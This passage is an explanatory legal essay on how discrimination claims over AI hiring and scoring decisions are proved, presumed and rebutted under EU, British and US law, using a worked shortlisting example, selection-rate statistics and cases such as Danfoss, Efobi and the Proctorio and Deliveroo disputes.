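# What evidence could justify an AI system's decision in a discrimination case

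## How a discrimination claim over an AI decision is built

Discrimination law forbids employers, lenders, landlords and public authorities from treating people worse because of traits such as race, sex, age or disability. It also restricts rules that look neutral but leave a group defined by such a trait worse off. Most of these laws are older than the software that now sorts job applications and loan requests, but they apply whether a manager or a model made the decision. A manager can testify about the reasons for a decision, but an organisation that relied on a model may have to show some other way how the decision was made, and often it did not build the model and cannot inspect how it works.

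### The parties and an example

Suppose an employer receives 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from women. It has bought a model that scores each CV, and it shortlists everyone who scores above a cut-off. The shortlist has 300 men and 210 women. The selection rates are therefore 30% for men and 21% for women, and the selection-rate ratio (the women's rate divided by the men's) is 0.70. If both groups had been selected at the same rate, 25.5%, the 510 places would have included 255 women, 45 more than were shortlisted. One of the women who was not shortlisted believes the model gave her a lower score because of her sex, and she brings a claim.

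The shortlisting example is fictional, but its parties are typical. The woman is the claimant. The employer is the deployer, meaning the organisation that uses an AI system to make or support decisions about people. The company that built the model is the vendor, or "provider" in the EU's AI Act. She would naturally bring her claim against the employer, because it turned her down. But an organisation that starts using AI rarely makes all the relevant choices about the system, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe. Other people made many of those choices earlier, and some of the effects appear only once the system is in use. The employer may therefore have to answer for design decisions it did not know about.

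The claimant knows even less, because she has only a rejection email. The employer holds the figures 300 and 210, and claimants often struggle to get such statistics.

### Who decides

In Britain, where a claim is heard depends on what the decision was about. According to the explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010*, employment tribunals hear claims about work, while the county court (in Scotland, the sheriff court) hears claims about services, public functions, premises, associations and most of education. The woman in the example would go to a tribunal. A man who thinks a bank's credit model discriminated against him would go to the county court, where the judge normally sits with an assessor who helps with the discrimination issues. Both tribunals and courts can award compensation, including for injured feelings. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body, also has enforcement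 powers under a separate Act.

In the European Union, national courts decide discrimination claims under national statutes that give effect to EU directives. They can ask the Court of Justice in Luxembourg what the EU rules mean, and sometimes must. Member states also maintain equality bodies, which Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues (2024), in *Non-discrimination law in Europe*, compare to data protection authorities. Equality bodies take complaints and give legal help, and in some countries they investigate on their own initiative or take offenders to court. Some also give opinions, which can carry weight with a court or regulator but may not bind anyone as a judgment does.

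In the United States, discrimination claims over hiring usually arise under Title VII of the federal Civil Rights Act of 1964, and federal courts ultimately decide what it means. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for workplace discrimination, can investigate and sue, and it publishes guidelines. Courts generally defer to these guidelines but don't have to follow them, according to the textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law*.

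### Direct and indirect discrimination

How a claim is built depends on which of two wrongs the claimant alleges. Direct discrimination is treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, a trait on which the law forbids discrimination. The other person can be hypothetical, as long as the deployer would have treated such a person better.

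Indirect discrimination has more elements. Under the EU directives, an apparently neutral "provision, criterion or practice" must put people with the characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The practice is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Part 2 of the *Equality Act 2010* has the same structure but also requires that the practice put the claimant, as well as her group, at that disadvantage. Since January 2024 the Act has also covered people outside the group who suffer substantively the same disadvantage. If the shortlisting model marks down career breaks, and more women than men have them, a man with a career break could bring a claim too.

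Nobody can tell from the figures 300 and 210 alone whether any discrimination in the example was direct or indirect. A model that took sex, or a field that amounts to the same thing, as an input and lowered women's scores for it would discriminate directly. If a model that penalised career breaks discriminated at all, it would do so indirectly.

In Europe and Britain, an employer can in principle always justify indirect discrimination, but mostly cannot justify direct discrimination. *Algorithmic discrimination*, a set of training slides by a barrister (Kelly-Lyth, 2025), describes the scope for this as very narrow and confines it to jobs for which the characteristic is a genuine occupational requirement. Britain makes a further exception for age, where an employer may defend less favourable treatment as "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". Outside such exceptions, an employer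 cannot defend direct discrimination with business reasons, however sensible they are.

Neither direct nor indirect discrimination requires a bad motive. Kelly-Lyth quotes Lord Phillips in a 2009 UK Supreme Court judgment on a school's admissions policy. He held that direct discrimination can arise from a ground that is "inherently racial", however benign the motive, or from a reason that was racial in the mind of the person deciding. Similarly, an AI model might use a criterion that is inherently tied to a protected characteristic, or it might reproduce the prejudices of the people whose decisions it learned from. Liability for indirect discrimination does not depend on intention, and Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues stress that a deployer remains responsible even if it proves that it did not know what its system was doing. In Britain, however, if an employer discriminated indirectly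 and unintentionally, the tribunal must consider other remedies before it awards damages.

The closest American equivalents to direct and indirect discrimination are disparate treatment and disparate impact, but the match is inexact. Disparate treatment requires intention or an explicit classification, and lawyers dispute whether unconscious bias can count. A model that unintentionally lowered women's scores might therefore be direct discrimination under British law without fitting easily into the American definition of disparate treatment. Disparate impact covers neutral practices with unequal effects, which an employer can defend by showing business necessity.

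The second doctrine, disparate impact, is under political attack. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to stop enforcing it. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the doctrine is unconstitutional as currently interpreted. The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson defend its validity in an essay whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). The EEOC may also rescind its decades-old hiring guidelines; a proposal to do so has reached the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. But the statute and the Supreme Court's decisions on it still stand, and a rejected applicant can still sue.

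### The stages of a case

A case can go through four stages, though many end early. First, the claimant has to raise a presumption of discrimination, also called a prima facie case, by showing enough that the respondent has to answer. The respondent may then offer a rebuttal, which is evidence that the alleged discrimination did not happen. Or it may offer a justification, which is a reason that makes the disadvantage lawful even though it is real. At the last stage, the court considers whether another practice would serve the same aim and do the group less harm. In Europe this is part of the justification, because a practice is hardly necessary if a less harmful one would do. In an American disparate-impact case it is a separate step, and the claimant has to identify the alternative.

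Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a 2014 Dutch case that shows the sequence without AI. The insurer Dazure sold life insurance online and set premiums partly by postcode. It knew the average income of each area, and people with low incomes die earlier on average. Dazure asked the Dutch equality body whether this discriminated against poorer people and therefore against people with an immigrant background.

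The body found the insurer's pricing by postcode lawful. It ruled out direct discrimination because the insurer asked for a postcode and never for ethnicity. It then considered indirect discrimination. Pricing by postcode was a neutral practice, but it put people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage, because in the Netherlands both postcode and low income correlate with that background. The insurer's aim of offering the lowest possible premium for each postcode category, with little paperwork, was legitimate. To assess whether the means were appropriate, the body consulted two academics, who confirmed that income is a good predictor of life expectancy. It also accepted that the means were necessary, because it found the disadvantage proportionate to the aim and found no other method that was equally practical and avoided the indirect discrimination.

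Poor customers from every background had also been paying more, but they had no case because Dutch equal treatment law does not protect people against discrimination by income.

The opinion's account of the steps is hard to improve on, but it is a less reliable guide to how a dispute over an AI system would end. Dazure itself requested the opinion, so there was no opposing claimant whose lawyers were looking for a cheaper or fairer method.

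### Producing evidence and convincing the court

The phrase "has to prove" can refer to two different duties. For example, a warehouse turns down a woman for a driving job and hires a man. The manager testifies that the man had more experience, but the application forms are missing and the woman remembers hearing a different reason at the interview. After listening to both, the judge cannot decide whom to believe.

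If the employer has only a burden of production, it just has to put forward some evidence of a lawful reason. It did, so the woman loses, because she had to convince the judge and the judge is undecided. If the employer has the burden of persuasion, she wins on the same testimony, because the employer was the one who had to convince the judge.

European and British law give the respondent the heavier duty once the presumption is in place. Under Part 9 of the *Equality Act 2010*, if there are facts from which a court could find discrimination in the absence of any other explanation, the court "must hold that the contravention occurred" unless the respondent shows that it did not. The EU directives likewise require the respondent to prove that there was no breach. A large body of case law governs how much a claimant must show before the burden shifts.

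In the usual framework for an American disparate treatment claim, the claimant must first show that she belongs to a protected class, was qualified, and did not get the job, and that the post stayed open or went to someone outside the class. The employer must then produce a legitimate reason, which the claimant must prove is a pretext. *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* presents this as one framework among several and calls the full picture "a vast morass". The employer has a heavier burden in a disparate impact claim. Since Congress amended Title VII in 1991, an employer that pleads business necessity has had to persuade the court of it.

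The two duties differ greatly when a decision rests on a scoring model. "She scored 61 and the cut-off was 65" is a reason, and would probably be enough as a bare answer. Convincing a tribunal that her sex had nothing to do with the score requires evidence of how the score was produced.

### What the employer has to work with

The employer in the shortlisting example might hold five things. One is the vendor's brochure, which is sales material. Another may be a validation report, a study of whether the score measures or predicts what the decision should depend on, such as performance after a year in the job. The vendor may well have run that study on other companies' staff. Logs record which CV received which score, on what date and from which version of the model. An audit compares the outcomes for men and women, though perhaps for last year's applicants. The vendor may also supply an explanation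 tool, separate software that estimates afterwards which parts of a CV raised or lowered the score.

These five pieces of evidence matter at different stages of a claim. Logs and an audit help show whether women fared worse, and the explanation tool, if it is trusted, helps show whether sex played a part. The validation report is relevant to justification. The brochure may be the only one of the five that anyone at the employer has read, but it has little value as evidence.

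### Why accuracy does not settle the matter

The brochure will probably include the claim the employer most wants to rely on, that the model is accurate. If the model is 90% accurate, it misjudges 200 of 2,000 applicants, more than four times the 45 women missing from the list. The overall percentage doesn't show whose CVs it got wrong.

A model measured against past decisions counts as accurate when it copies them faithfully, even if they were discriminatory. In the 1980s, a British medical school wrote a program to sort its applicants, using admission files from earlier years as examples of good decisions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, evidently because the earlier selectors had. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a medical journal's conclusion that the program had added no new prejudice and had only reflected what the school was already doing.

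The same problem can arise without a prejudiced selector. Someone has to define a "good employee" before a model can be built to predict who will be one. If they define it as someone who is rarely late, and people with an immigrant background tend to live further from work and depend on unreliable trains, a model can predict lateness perfectly and still screen out people who are better at the job in every other respect.

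Accuracy does not defeat a claim of direct discrimination. If women had on average left this employer sooner than men, using an applicant's sex would help the model predict who would stay. But that use of sex is what the claimant complains of, and accurate prediction is not one of the narrow exceptions.

Accuracy helps an employer defend against an indirect discrimination claim, since a score that predicts nothing can hardly be a suitable means to any aim. But accuracy alone is not enough. In the Dazure case, the experts agreed that income was a good predictor, and the Dutch body still asked whether the disadvantage was proportionate and whether another method would have been as practical. An employer with a flawless validation report would face the same questions about the 45 women, starting with whether a different model or cut-off would have found equally good staff and excluded fewer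 of the women.

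## When the burden of proof passes to the deployer

The employer in the shortlisting example has to answer such questions only if the claimant first raises a presumption of discrimination. Until she does, the employer can win without explaining anything. The European Union, Britain and the United States differ on how much she has to show and how heavy a duty the employer then takes on.

### The European rule

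Under the EU's equality directives, the burden of proof passes once the claimant establishes "facts from which it may be presumed" that discrimination occurred. *Proving discrimination* (Mealha, 2026), a set of seminar slides by a legal adviser at the EU's General Court, divides what the claimant must establish into a protected characteristic, worse treatment or a worse effect, and an apparent causal link between them. The woman in the example can easily prove her sex and her rejection, but the link is hard to establish.

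According to Kogovšek Šalamon (2026), in *The Distribution of the Burden of Proof in EU Antidiscrimination Law*, the Court of Justice has not settled how strong the appearance of a link must be. The nearest thing to guidance is a 2012 opinion by Advocate General Kokott, who advised the court. She warned that if claimants needed a high degree of certainty, the special rule would be "practically redundant", because anyone with that much proof could win under the ordinary rules. But Mealha notes that the opinion also called for a fair balance between the parties and described the claimant's burden as modified, not removed.

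The rule came from a Danish pay dispute. The manufacturer Danfoss paid individual supplements on top of basic wages, and its workers could not find out what the supplements were for. Figures for 157 workers between 1982 and 1986 showed that men earned on average 6.85% more than women in the same wage group, but no woman could identify the supplement she had missed.

In 1989 the Court of Justice placed the burden of proof on the employer, but only when two conditions were met. The pay system had to be "totally lacking in transparency", and a woman had to establish that average pay was lower for women across a relatively large number of employees (ruling quoted in Sand, 2021, *Proving discrimination*). The court recognised that an employer with secret criteria would then have to show how it had applied them to defend itself, and so would be "forced to make his system of pay transparent".

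An unexplained difference does not always shift the burden of proof. *Proving Discrimination* (Bolger, 2026) cites the *Dansk Industri* case, where the court held that a difference in average pay between groups of pieceworkers did not by itself establish discrimination. Pieceworkers may earn different amounts because they produce different amounts. The 1995 judgment did allow the burden to shift if nobody could identify the factors behind the piece rates, which is close to the rule in *Danfoss*.

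Good statistics can be enough to shift the burden of proof, even when the employer has hidden nothing. In *Enderby* (1993), speech therapists in Britain's National Health Service, most of them women, earned less than pharmacists, most of them men. The therapists could not prove why. The Court of Justice held that if significant statistics showed an appreciable pay gap between two jobs of equal value, one done almost entirely by women and the other mainly by men, the employer had to show objective reasons for the gap, unrelated to sex.

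### A claimant without figures

A rejected applicant usually has no statistics about the employer. The leading case on whether she can demand them is *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Meister, a Russian national born in 1961, applied twice to a German company that wanted an experienced software developer. The company rejected her both times without interviewing her or giving a reason. She asked the German courts to order it to produce the file of the person it had hired.

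EU law gave her no right to that information. But the court held that a refusal to grant *any* access could be one of the factors in establishing a presumption of discrimination. The German judges could also take into account that the company did not dispute her expertise and still had not interviewed her. An employer that refuses to say anything about its model therefore takes a risk, though its refusal is only one factor among several. (Whether a court can order it to disclose is a separate question of procedure.)

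In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (2019), the Court of Justice also helped a claimant by letting her use less specific figures. The Medical University of Vienna had employed a researcher on 11 fixed-term contracts. Austrian law let universities keep part-timers on such contracts for longer than full-timers, normally eight years instead of six, and she argued that this affected women more. She could not get figures for the staff the law covered. The court allowed her to rely on statistics about part-time workers in Austria in general (Kager, 2020, *An undefined number of consecutive fixed-term contracts*).

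That ruling would only partly help the woman in the shortlisting example. Anyone could read the Austrian rule in a statute, and the missing fact was how many women it affected. When a model scores applicants, the claimant does not know the rule either. National statistics might show that women take more career breaks than men, but she would still need some evidence that this model gives people lower scores for career breaks.

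The claimant could try to get this evidence by testing the system. *Challenges of Direct Discrimination in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Parviainen, 2024) suggests that applicants submit pairs of CVs that differ only in the protected characteristic and compare the results. If a model consistently scores women's CVs below equivalent men's, courts could infer less favourable treatment from those scores, and the claimant would not have to show how the software works internally. Unlike the figures 300 and 210 alone, such a test could point to direct discrimination.

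Systems built on large language models can score the same CV differently each time, but if someone runs the same pair of CVs a hundred times, the random variation largely averages out and a consistent penalty remains. Parviainen doubts that such tests are credible for these systems because of the variation, but this seems too pessimistic. The practical obstacles are more serious. Few employers would process a hundred near-identical applications from a stranger, and the vendor may have changed the model since the claimant applied.

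### Britain and the silent employer

British courts apply section 136 of the Equality Act 2010 in two stages. First the claimant has to prove facts that call for an explanation, and then the employer must prove that the protected characteristic played no part in its reasons. Letwin and Rendall-Neal, in *Efobi v Royal Mail Group*, trace this method to guidelines in *Igen v Wong*, a 2005 Court of Appeal decision on the Act's predecessors. The judges in *Igen* added that tribunals should normally expect cogent evidence at the second stage, because the employer usually has the facts.

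At the first stage, a claimant must show more than a difference in sex and a difference in treatment. The Court of Appeal held in *Madarassy v Nomura* (2007) that those two facts show only that discrimination is possible. A claim would fail at this stage if a woman showed only that the model shortlisted a man.

The modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *Royal Mail Group Ltd v Efobi* (2021). Efobi, a Nigerian-born postman with computing qualifications, applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 managerial and technical jobs at Royal Mail. The Equality Act 2010 had replaced the words "the complainant proves facts" with "if there are facts", and he argued that this meant he no longer had to prove anything at the first stage. The judges unanimously disagreed. At that stage, a tribunal must consider evidence from both sides, except the employer's explanation for its conduct. The claimant must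 still show that the facts he relies on are more likely than not to be true.

Royal Mail did not call any of the people who rejected Efobi, but sent two managers who could describe in general terms how recruitment worked. An employer that relies on a scoring model might well do the same and send someone from human resources to describe the software. The UK Supreme Court left tribunals to use common sense in deciding what to infer from a witness's absence. They can consider whether the witness was available, what he or she could have said, what other evidence there was on the point and how much the point mattered. Efobi wanted the tribunal to infer that the recruiters knew his race and that the successful candidates were of a different race. He would have lost even if it had, because those two facts alone do not suggest discrimination.

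The court ruled that, at the first stage, tribunals may not hold an employer's failure to explain its decision against it, though they may draw inferences from other gaps in the evidence. Letwin and Rendall-Neal criticise the judges for choosing this rule without openly considering alternatives, such as weighing all the evidence together.

The distinction between a missing explanation and withheld facts is important for AI systems. If the employer cannot say why the model gave the woman a score of 61, the missing explanation does not count against the employer at the first stage. But if the employer refuses to reveal how many men and women it shortlisted, which it could count in a few minutes, a tribunal could reasonably infer that the numbers would not help the employer. Read this way, *Efobi* largely fits with *Meister*, where the employer had withheld facts about the successful applicant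 as well as its reasons.

A claim of indirect discrimination suits an opaque model better. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants had to pass a test to be eligible for promotion. Candidates from ethnic minorities passed at about 40% of the rate of white candidates, and nobody could work out why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants did not need to explain the gap, but had to show that the test put their group and themselves at a disadvantage. The Home Office could then try to justify the test or show that a particular person had failed for an unrelated reason. In the same way, the woman in the example can base her claim on the model's results for each group, if she can get them, without knowing how the model works.

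### The United States: production or persuasion

The first step of a disparate treatment claim in American law is to establish a prima facie case, which is easy but gains the claimant little. For example, a qualified woman can usually establish one if an employer rejects her and continues to consider men. The framework comes from *McDonnell Douglas v Green* (1973), in which a Black mechanic and civil rights activist sued an aircraft manufacturer that had refused to rehire him.

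The employer then bears only a burden of production. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v Burdine* (1981), the US Supreme Court unanimously overruled an appeals court that had required the employer to prove its reasons. The employer's evidence must still be clear enough to give the claimant a fair chance to show that the stated reason is a pretext. If the employer offers nothing and the court believes the claimant's facts, she wins. But under *St. Mary's Honor Center v Hicks* (1993), she does not automatically win if the court disbelieves the employer's reason.

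A score of 61 against a cut-off of 65 arguably should not meet that standard by itself, because the claimant can challenge very little about a score without knowing what it measures.

Under the Civil Rights Act of 1991, a claimant alleging disparate impact must first persuade the court that the employer uses a particular practice and that this practice causes a disparate impact. If the claimant does so, the employer must prove that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Act reversed *Wards Cove v Atonio* (1989), in which the Supreme Court had left the burden of persuasion with the claimant.

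Claimants often struggle to isolate a particular practice when hiring depends on interviews, references and a manager's instinct. This is much simpler in the shortlisting example, because every applicant went through the same model and cut-off, and the employer recorded the result. The claimant would not have to say which of the model's inputs caused the disparity if nobody can separate them, because the Act lets a court treat inseparable elements of a decision process as one practice. Isolating the practice would be harder if recruiters had overridden some of the scores before the employer counted the 300 and the 210.

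Age claims come under a different statute, with an easier defence but a similar burden. In *Meacham v Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), Knolls had to cut staff, so it had managers score employees by hand on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and added points for years of service. Of the 31 employees it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Supreme Court held that an employer that relies on a "reasonable factor other than age" must persuade the court of it, not merely produce evidence. The employer does not have to show business necessity, and the employee still has to identify the specific practice responsible. Federal courts have disagreed about whether job applicants can bring this kind of age claim.

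### How large a gap is enough

Suppose the claimant obtains the figures. Under a rule of thumb in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, American agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the most selected group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. In the example, the women's rate is 0.70 of the men's, and the employer would have had to shortlist 240 women instead of 210 to reach four-fifths. The rule is not a statutory test, and courts can find a disparate impact even when the ratio is above four-fifths, or find none when it is below.

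Courts also want to know whether chance could have produced the gap. The usual test supposes that the model has the same underlying selection rate for both sexes, here the overall 25.5%, and asks how much the two observed rates would typically differ by luck. That typical difference is the standard error:

√(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.0195

The actual difference is 0.09, or about 4.6 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in a million. In 1977, the Supreme Court treated differences of more than two or three standard deviations as suspect in *Castaneda v Partida* and *Hazelwood School District v United States*, and the shortlisting gap is well beyond that. The test rules out chance as a plausible cause, but the gap could still reflect a real difference in qualifications.

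With fewer applicants, the same selection rates prove much less:

| Applicants of each sex | Men shortlisted | Women shortlisted | Selection-rate ratio | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 100,000 | 30,000 | 29,000 | 0.97 | 4.9 |

The selection ratio and the test for chance are not much use without each other. With 100 applicants of each sex, the ratio is still 0.70, but chance would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. With ten of each, one more woman on the shortlist would close the gap. The last row shows that a very large employer can have a difference that is almost certainly not due to chance but is small enough to pass the four-fifths guideline easily.

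A small employer's figures can also become stronger evidence over several rounds. If the round with 100 applicants of each sex came out the same way five times, the pooled gap would be 3.3 standard errors. European law allows this argument, since Mealha cites *Seymour-Smith* for the point that a smaller but persistent difference can also count.

The EU has no equivalent of the American four-fifths guideline. Older rulings used phrases such as a "much lower proportion" or a "considerably smaller percentage". The current directives require only a "particular disadvantage", which Kogovšek Šalamon reads as possibly less demanding. In the Danfoss case, women earned about 94% of what men earned. A lawyer applying the American threshold would have dismissed that gap as trivial, although the threshold is meant for selection rates rather than pay.

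Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, regard this flexibility as deliberate and mostly good, because the seriousness of a disparity depends on the harm and the group affected. But they warn that in AI cases, without a common measure, a deployer can pick whichever fairness statistic makes its system look best. They propose that everyone start from one statistic, conditional demographic disparity, and that judges decide what it means in each case.

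The measure compares a group's share of the people who were rejected with its share of the people who succeeded. Women make up 53% of the rejected applicants (790 of 1,490) and 41% of the shortlist (210 of 510). The "conditional" part repeats the comparison among people who are alike in some relevant respect. Suppose the employer was filling two kinds of post, and the model shortlisted 45% of applicants for technical posts and 15% for office posts, regardless of sex. If 500 men and 200 women applied for the technical posts and everyone else applied for the office posts, the model would still shortlist 300 men and 210 women. But within each kind of post, women's share of the rejected would equal their share of the shortlisted, so the disparity would disappear.

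This would be a good answer to the claim if the two kinds of post were real. But a deployer could shrink a disparity in the same way by comparing only people with equally long career breaks, even when the claimant is objecting to a penalty for career breaks. A court would have to decide which comparisons are legitimate before it could use the statistic. Wachter and colleagues accept that judges should make these choices, and their proposal sets no threshold at which the burden would pass. Its main benefit would be to give both sides the same starting figures, which is useful when one side holds all the data.

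### Should opacity alone move the burden?

Danfoss's pay system resembles a modern scoring model in that both give people different results based on criteria they cannot see. In Danfoss, the burden of proof shifted because the pay system was opaque and the women also showed a 6.85% gap in average pay. Kogovšek Šalamon at one point summarises the case as holding that a lack of transparency is enough, but elsewhere in the same slides correctly adds that there must also be plausible signs of discrimination. Still, a court could extend the idea and require every deployer of an opaque model to prove that it did not discriminate.

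There is a decent case for shifting the burden to the employer when its system is opaque. The employer chose the system and can demand information about it from the vendor, as Parviainen points out, while an applicant can do neither. Applicants may also have no reason to suspect discrimination. A prejudiced interviewer sometimes says something revealing, but people whom a model screens out may never learn that it treated their group differently. Wachter and colleagues consider this problem serious enough to undermine the way discrimination law has always detected cases. Shifting the burden would also give employers a reason to buy systems they can explain, much as the Danfoss ruling gave them a reason to explain how they set pay.

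But opacity is not evidence of discrimination. A fair model and a biased one can be equally hard to understand, so a judge who knows only that a model is opaque has no reason to think it treated women worse. The rule would also fail to pick out the people with good claims, because all 1,490 rejected applicants in the example have a sex, an age and an ethnic origin. Each of them, including the 700 men, could make the employer prove that none of these characteristics played a part. The Court of Appeal had a similar worry in *Ayodele v Citylink* (2017). Letwin and Rendall-Neal report that the court defended the first stage as protection for respondents against mere assertions.

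Many human recruiters also cannot say exactly why they preferred one CV to another, and in *Efobi* the burden stayed with the claimant although none of the decision-makers gave evidence. An employer can run a model again on altered CVs but cannot do that with a recruiter's judgment, so a defender of the rule could argue that it is fairer to ask for proof about the model. However, being able to test the model shows that the employer could carry the burden, not that the claimant has given any reason to impose it.

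Parviainen would require more than opacity to shift the burden. It could pass if the applicant met the advertised criteria, had a protected characteristic and was not chosen, and if a similar test application without signs of the characteristic did better. Less evidence could be enough if the employer had ignored its legal duties to inform applicants, and a complete failure to inform them might be enough by itself. Parviainen drew some support from a proposed EU directive on AI liability, which would have let courts presume fault when a defendant disobeyed a disclosure order, but the European Commission has since withdrawn it. Parviainen also accepts that an employer that doesn't know how its system works may find the presumption of discrimination impossible to rebut, so that in practice only explainable systems would be safe to use. That may overstate the effect, because an employer can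 test an opaque model's decisions without being able to explain how it makes them.

The more defensible rule is that a claimant needs less other evidence when the system is opaque. The Dutch equality body took roughly this approach to exam-proctoring software in Amsterdam, where a student could point to her own trouble with the system and to research on face detection. In the shortlisting example with 100 applicants of each sex, a gap of 1.5 standard errors is weak evidence. If the employer had published simple scoring criteria that anyone could check, a court could fairly dismiss the claim. If the model is opaque and the employer has withheld the results of its last ten hiring rounds, the same gap should be enough to require the employer to produce those results and prove its case.

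## Evidence that the system did not discriminate

A deployer that has to prove its case can rebut the claim or justify the result, and the two require different evidence. To rebut the claim in the shortlisting example, the employer has to find out what the model did with the applications. To justify the result, it has to explain what the jobs require and why using the score is a reasonable way to fill them.

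An employer can normally defend itself against a claim of direct discrimination only by rebutting it. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (Sargeant and Magnusson, 2025) quotes Lady Hale in the UK Supreme Court's 2009 judgment on school admissions, who said that however justifiable the treatment and however benign the motives, "the law admits of no defence". The employer therefore has to show that sex made no difference to the claimant's result.

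An employer can rebut an indirect claim too, by showing that the model did not put women at a disadvantage or that this claimant failed for an unrelated reason. The "legitimate reason" an American employer has to produce in a disparate treatment case is also a rebuttal, because it attributes the decision to something other than sex.

### Robin Pocornie's exams

In a Dutch case over exam software, one attempt to rebut the claim of discrimination failed, but another succeeded ten months later. In the academic year 2020/21, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam held most of its exams online and used Proctorio software to prevent cheating. Before students could see the questions, an algorithm checked their webcam image for a face. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, got messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark". She also lost access several times during an exam and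 had to log in again. She ended up taking exams with a bright light shining in her face.

The university denied discriminating, so Pocornie went to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, whose decisions are not binding. The Institute explained its interim decision of December 2022 in a press release, which PONT Data&Privacy published as *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022). Pocornie had no effective way to examine the software, so the Institute let her rely on general research, which had found that face detection tends to work worse on darker skin. Both sides also agreed that the software had caused her trouble on some occasions. Together these facts raised a presumption of discrimination.

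By then, the university had already asked Proctorio, which denied any discrimination and cited an outside study that had found none. But the study was not public, and the Institute could not check it. The university also said it had found nothing exceptional in its logs about her log-ins and restarts, although it had not compared her properly with other students. Erasmus Magazine reported that the university had given no average log-in time for anyone else. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to produce better evidence.

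The university then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors, according to the *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), a newsletter from the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom. According to the university's investigation, as reported in Proctorio's *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Pocornie got into each of her 15 exams within a minute, except for one delay of two minutes. During that delay, she and a support agent traced the problem to her glasses over chat, and she passed the check after adjusting or removing them.

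In October 2023 the Institute accepted the rebuttal. NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* reported that the Institute found she had no more log-in problems than other students, and attributed her problems to an unstable internet connection or her glasses. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software did not discriminate against VU student after all* reported that the Institute also did not fault the university for failing to test the software beforehand, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic. But the Institute did find that the university had discriminated in how it handled her complaint, which it had left for seven months.

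The comparison with other students matters because it is hard to say that the software put Pocornie at a disadvantage if she got in as easily as everyone else. But entry times do not record a restart halfway through an exam, and a student who has learned to switch on a lamp first may get in quickly only because of the lamp.

The explanation about her glasses does not rule out skin colour as a cause. In an invented example, the software detects a face if the image scores at least 50. A light-skinned face scores 90, dark skin in poor light takes off 30 points, and glasses take off 20. A dark-skinned student with glasses scores 40 and fails. Without them she would score 60 and pass, so the glasses did cause the failure. But a light-skinned student with the same glasses would score 70 and pass, so skin colour caused it as well. A better test would compare students with different skin colours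 who wear the same glasses in the same light.

Jansen Reventlow (2023), in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, objected that the university had "mainly relied on the statements of Proctorio". Bits of Freedom regretted that the Institute had examined only Pocornie's case, not the software in general. This narrow scope limits what anyone can conclude from the ruling, but it was not necessarily a mistake. Pocornie alleged that the university had disadvantaged her, and a deployer can rebut such a claim without proving anything about other users.

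The ruling did not establish that Proctorio detects all faces equally well. The Institute thought it "entirely possible" that such software could discriminate in a different situation. Six days before the ruling, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published its own test, in which the software was worst at detecting Black faces. Proctorio replied that none of the test images came from a webcam, according to PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023).

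A student researcher had reached a similar result in 2021. He concluded that Proctorio's detector behaved identically to OpenCV, a free image-recognition program, and then tested OpenCV on a varied set of faces. According to the AI Incident Database, it missed Black faces more than half the time and found fewer than 75% of faces even in the group it detected best. Proctorio's objection about webcams is fair, because lighting and camera quality affect how often the software fails in a real exam. But nobody outside the company can tell whether its own audit avoided the same problem. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Proctorio offers its audit reports to current and prospective customers, which does not help a student.

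A similar British dispute ended without a ruling on the evidence. Mezei and Träger report in *The Digital Equality Turn in the EU* that a courier sued Uber Eats after its selfie checks repeatedly locked the courier out, and that the company settled in 2024.

### Deliveroo's ranking

The food delivery company Deliveroo lost a case in Bologna after giving the court much less evidence than the Dutch university eventually produced. Clifford Chance's *The Italian courts lead the way on explainable AI* (2021) describes how Deliveroo's Italian riders booked their working sessions on Mondays, in an order that depended on a score. The score combined a rider's reliability with how often they were available at peak times, such as Saturday evenings. The top 15% of riders could book from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m. and the other 60% from 5 p.m., when fewer sessions were left. Riders lost points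 if they cancelled less than 24 hours ahead or failed to log in on time.

Three trade unions sued in December 2019, arguing that the score penalised riders for missing a session even when they were on strike, ill or looking after a child. Strikers could rely on discrimination law because Italy's highest court had treated union membership as a protected "personal belief".

According to the judge's order of 31 December 2020 (Tribunale di Bologna, 2021), Deliveroo said that riders could work without booking, that cancelling a session right up to its start did not affect their statistics, and that its algorithm, Frank, only assigned deliveries and had nothing to do with the score. Deliveroo could have supported the point about cancellations with a few riders' statistics from before and after they cancelled late. But the court could not review the content of the algorithm, according to IOE, an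 employers' organisation. The judge had to rely on the rules and penalties that applied to riders, and on testimony from both sides' witnesses.

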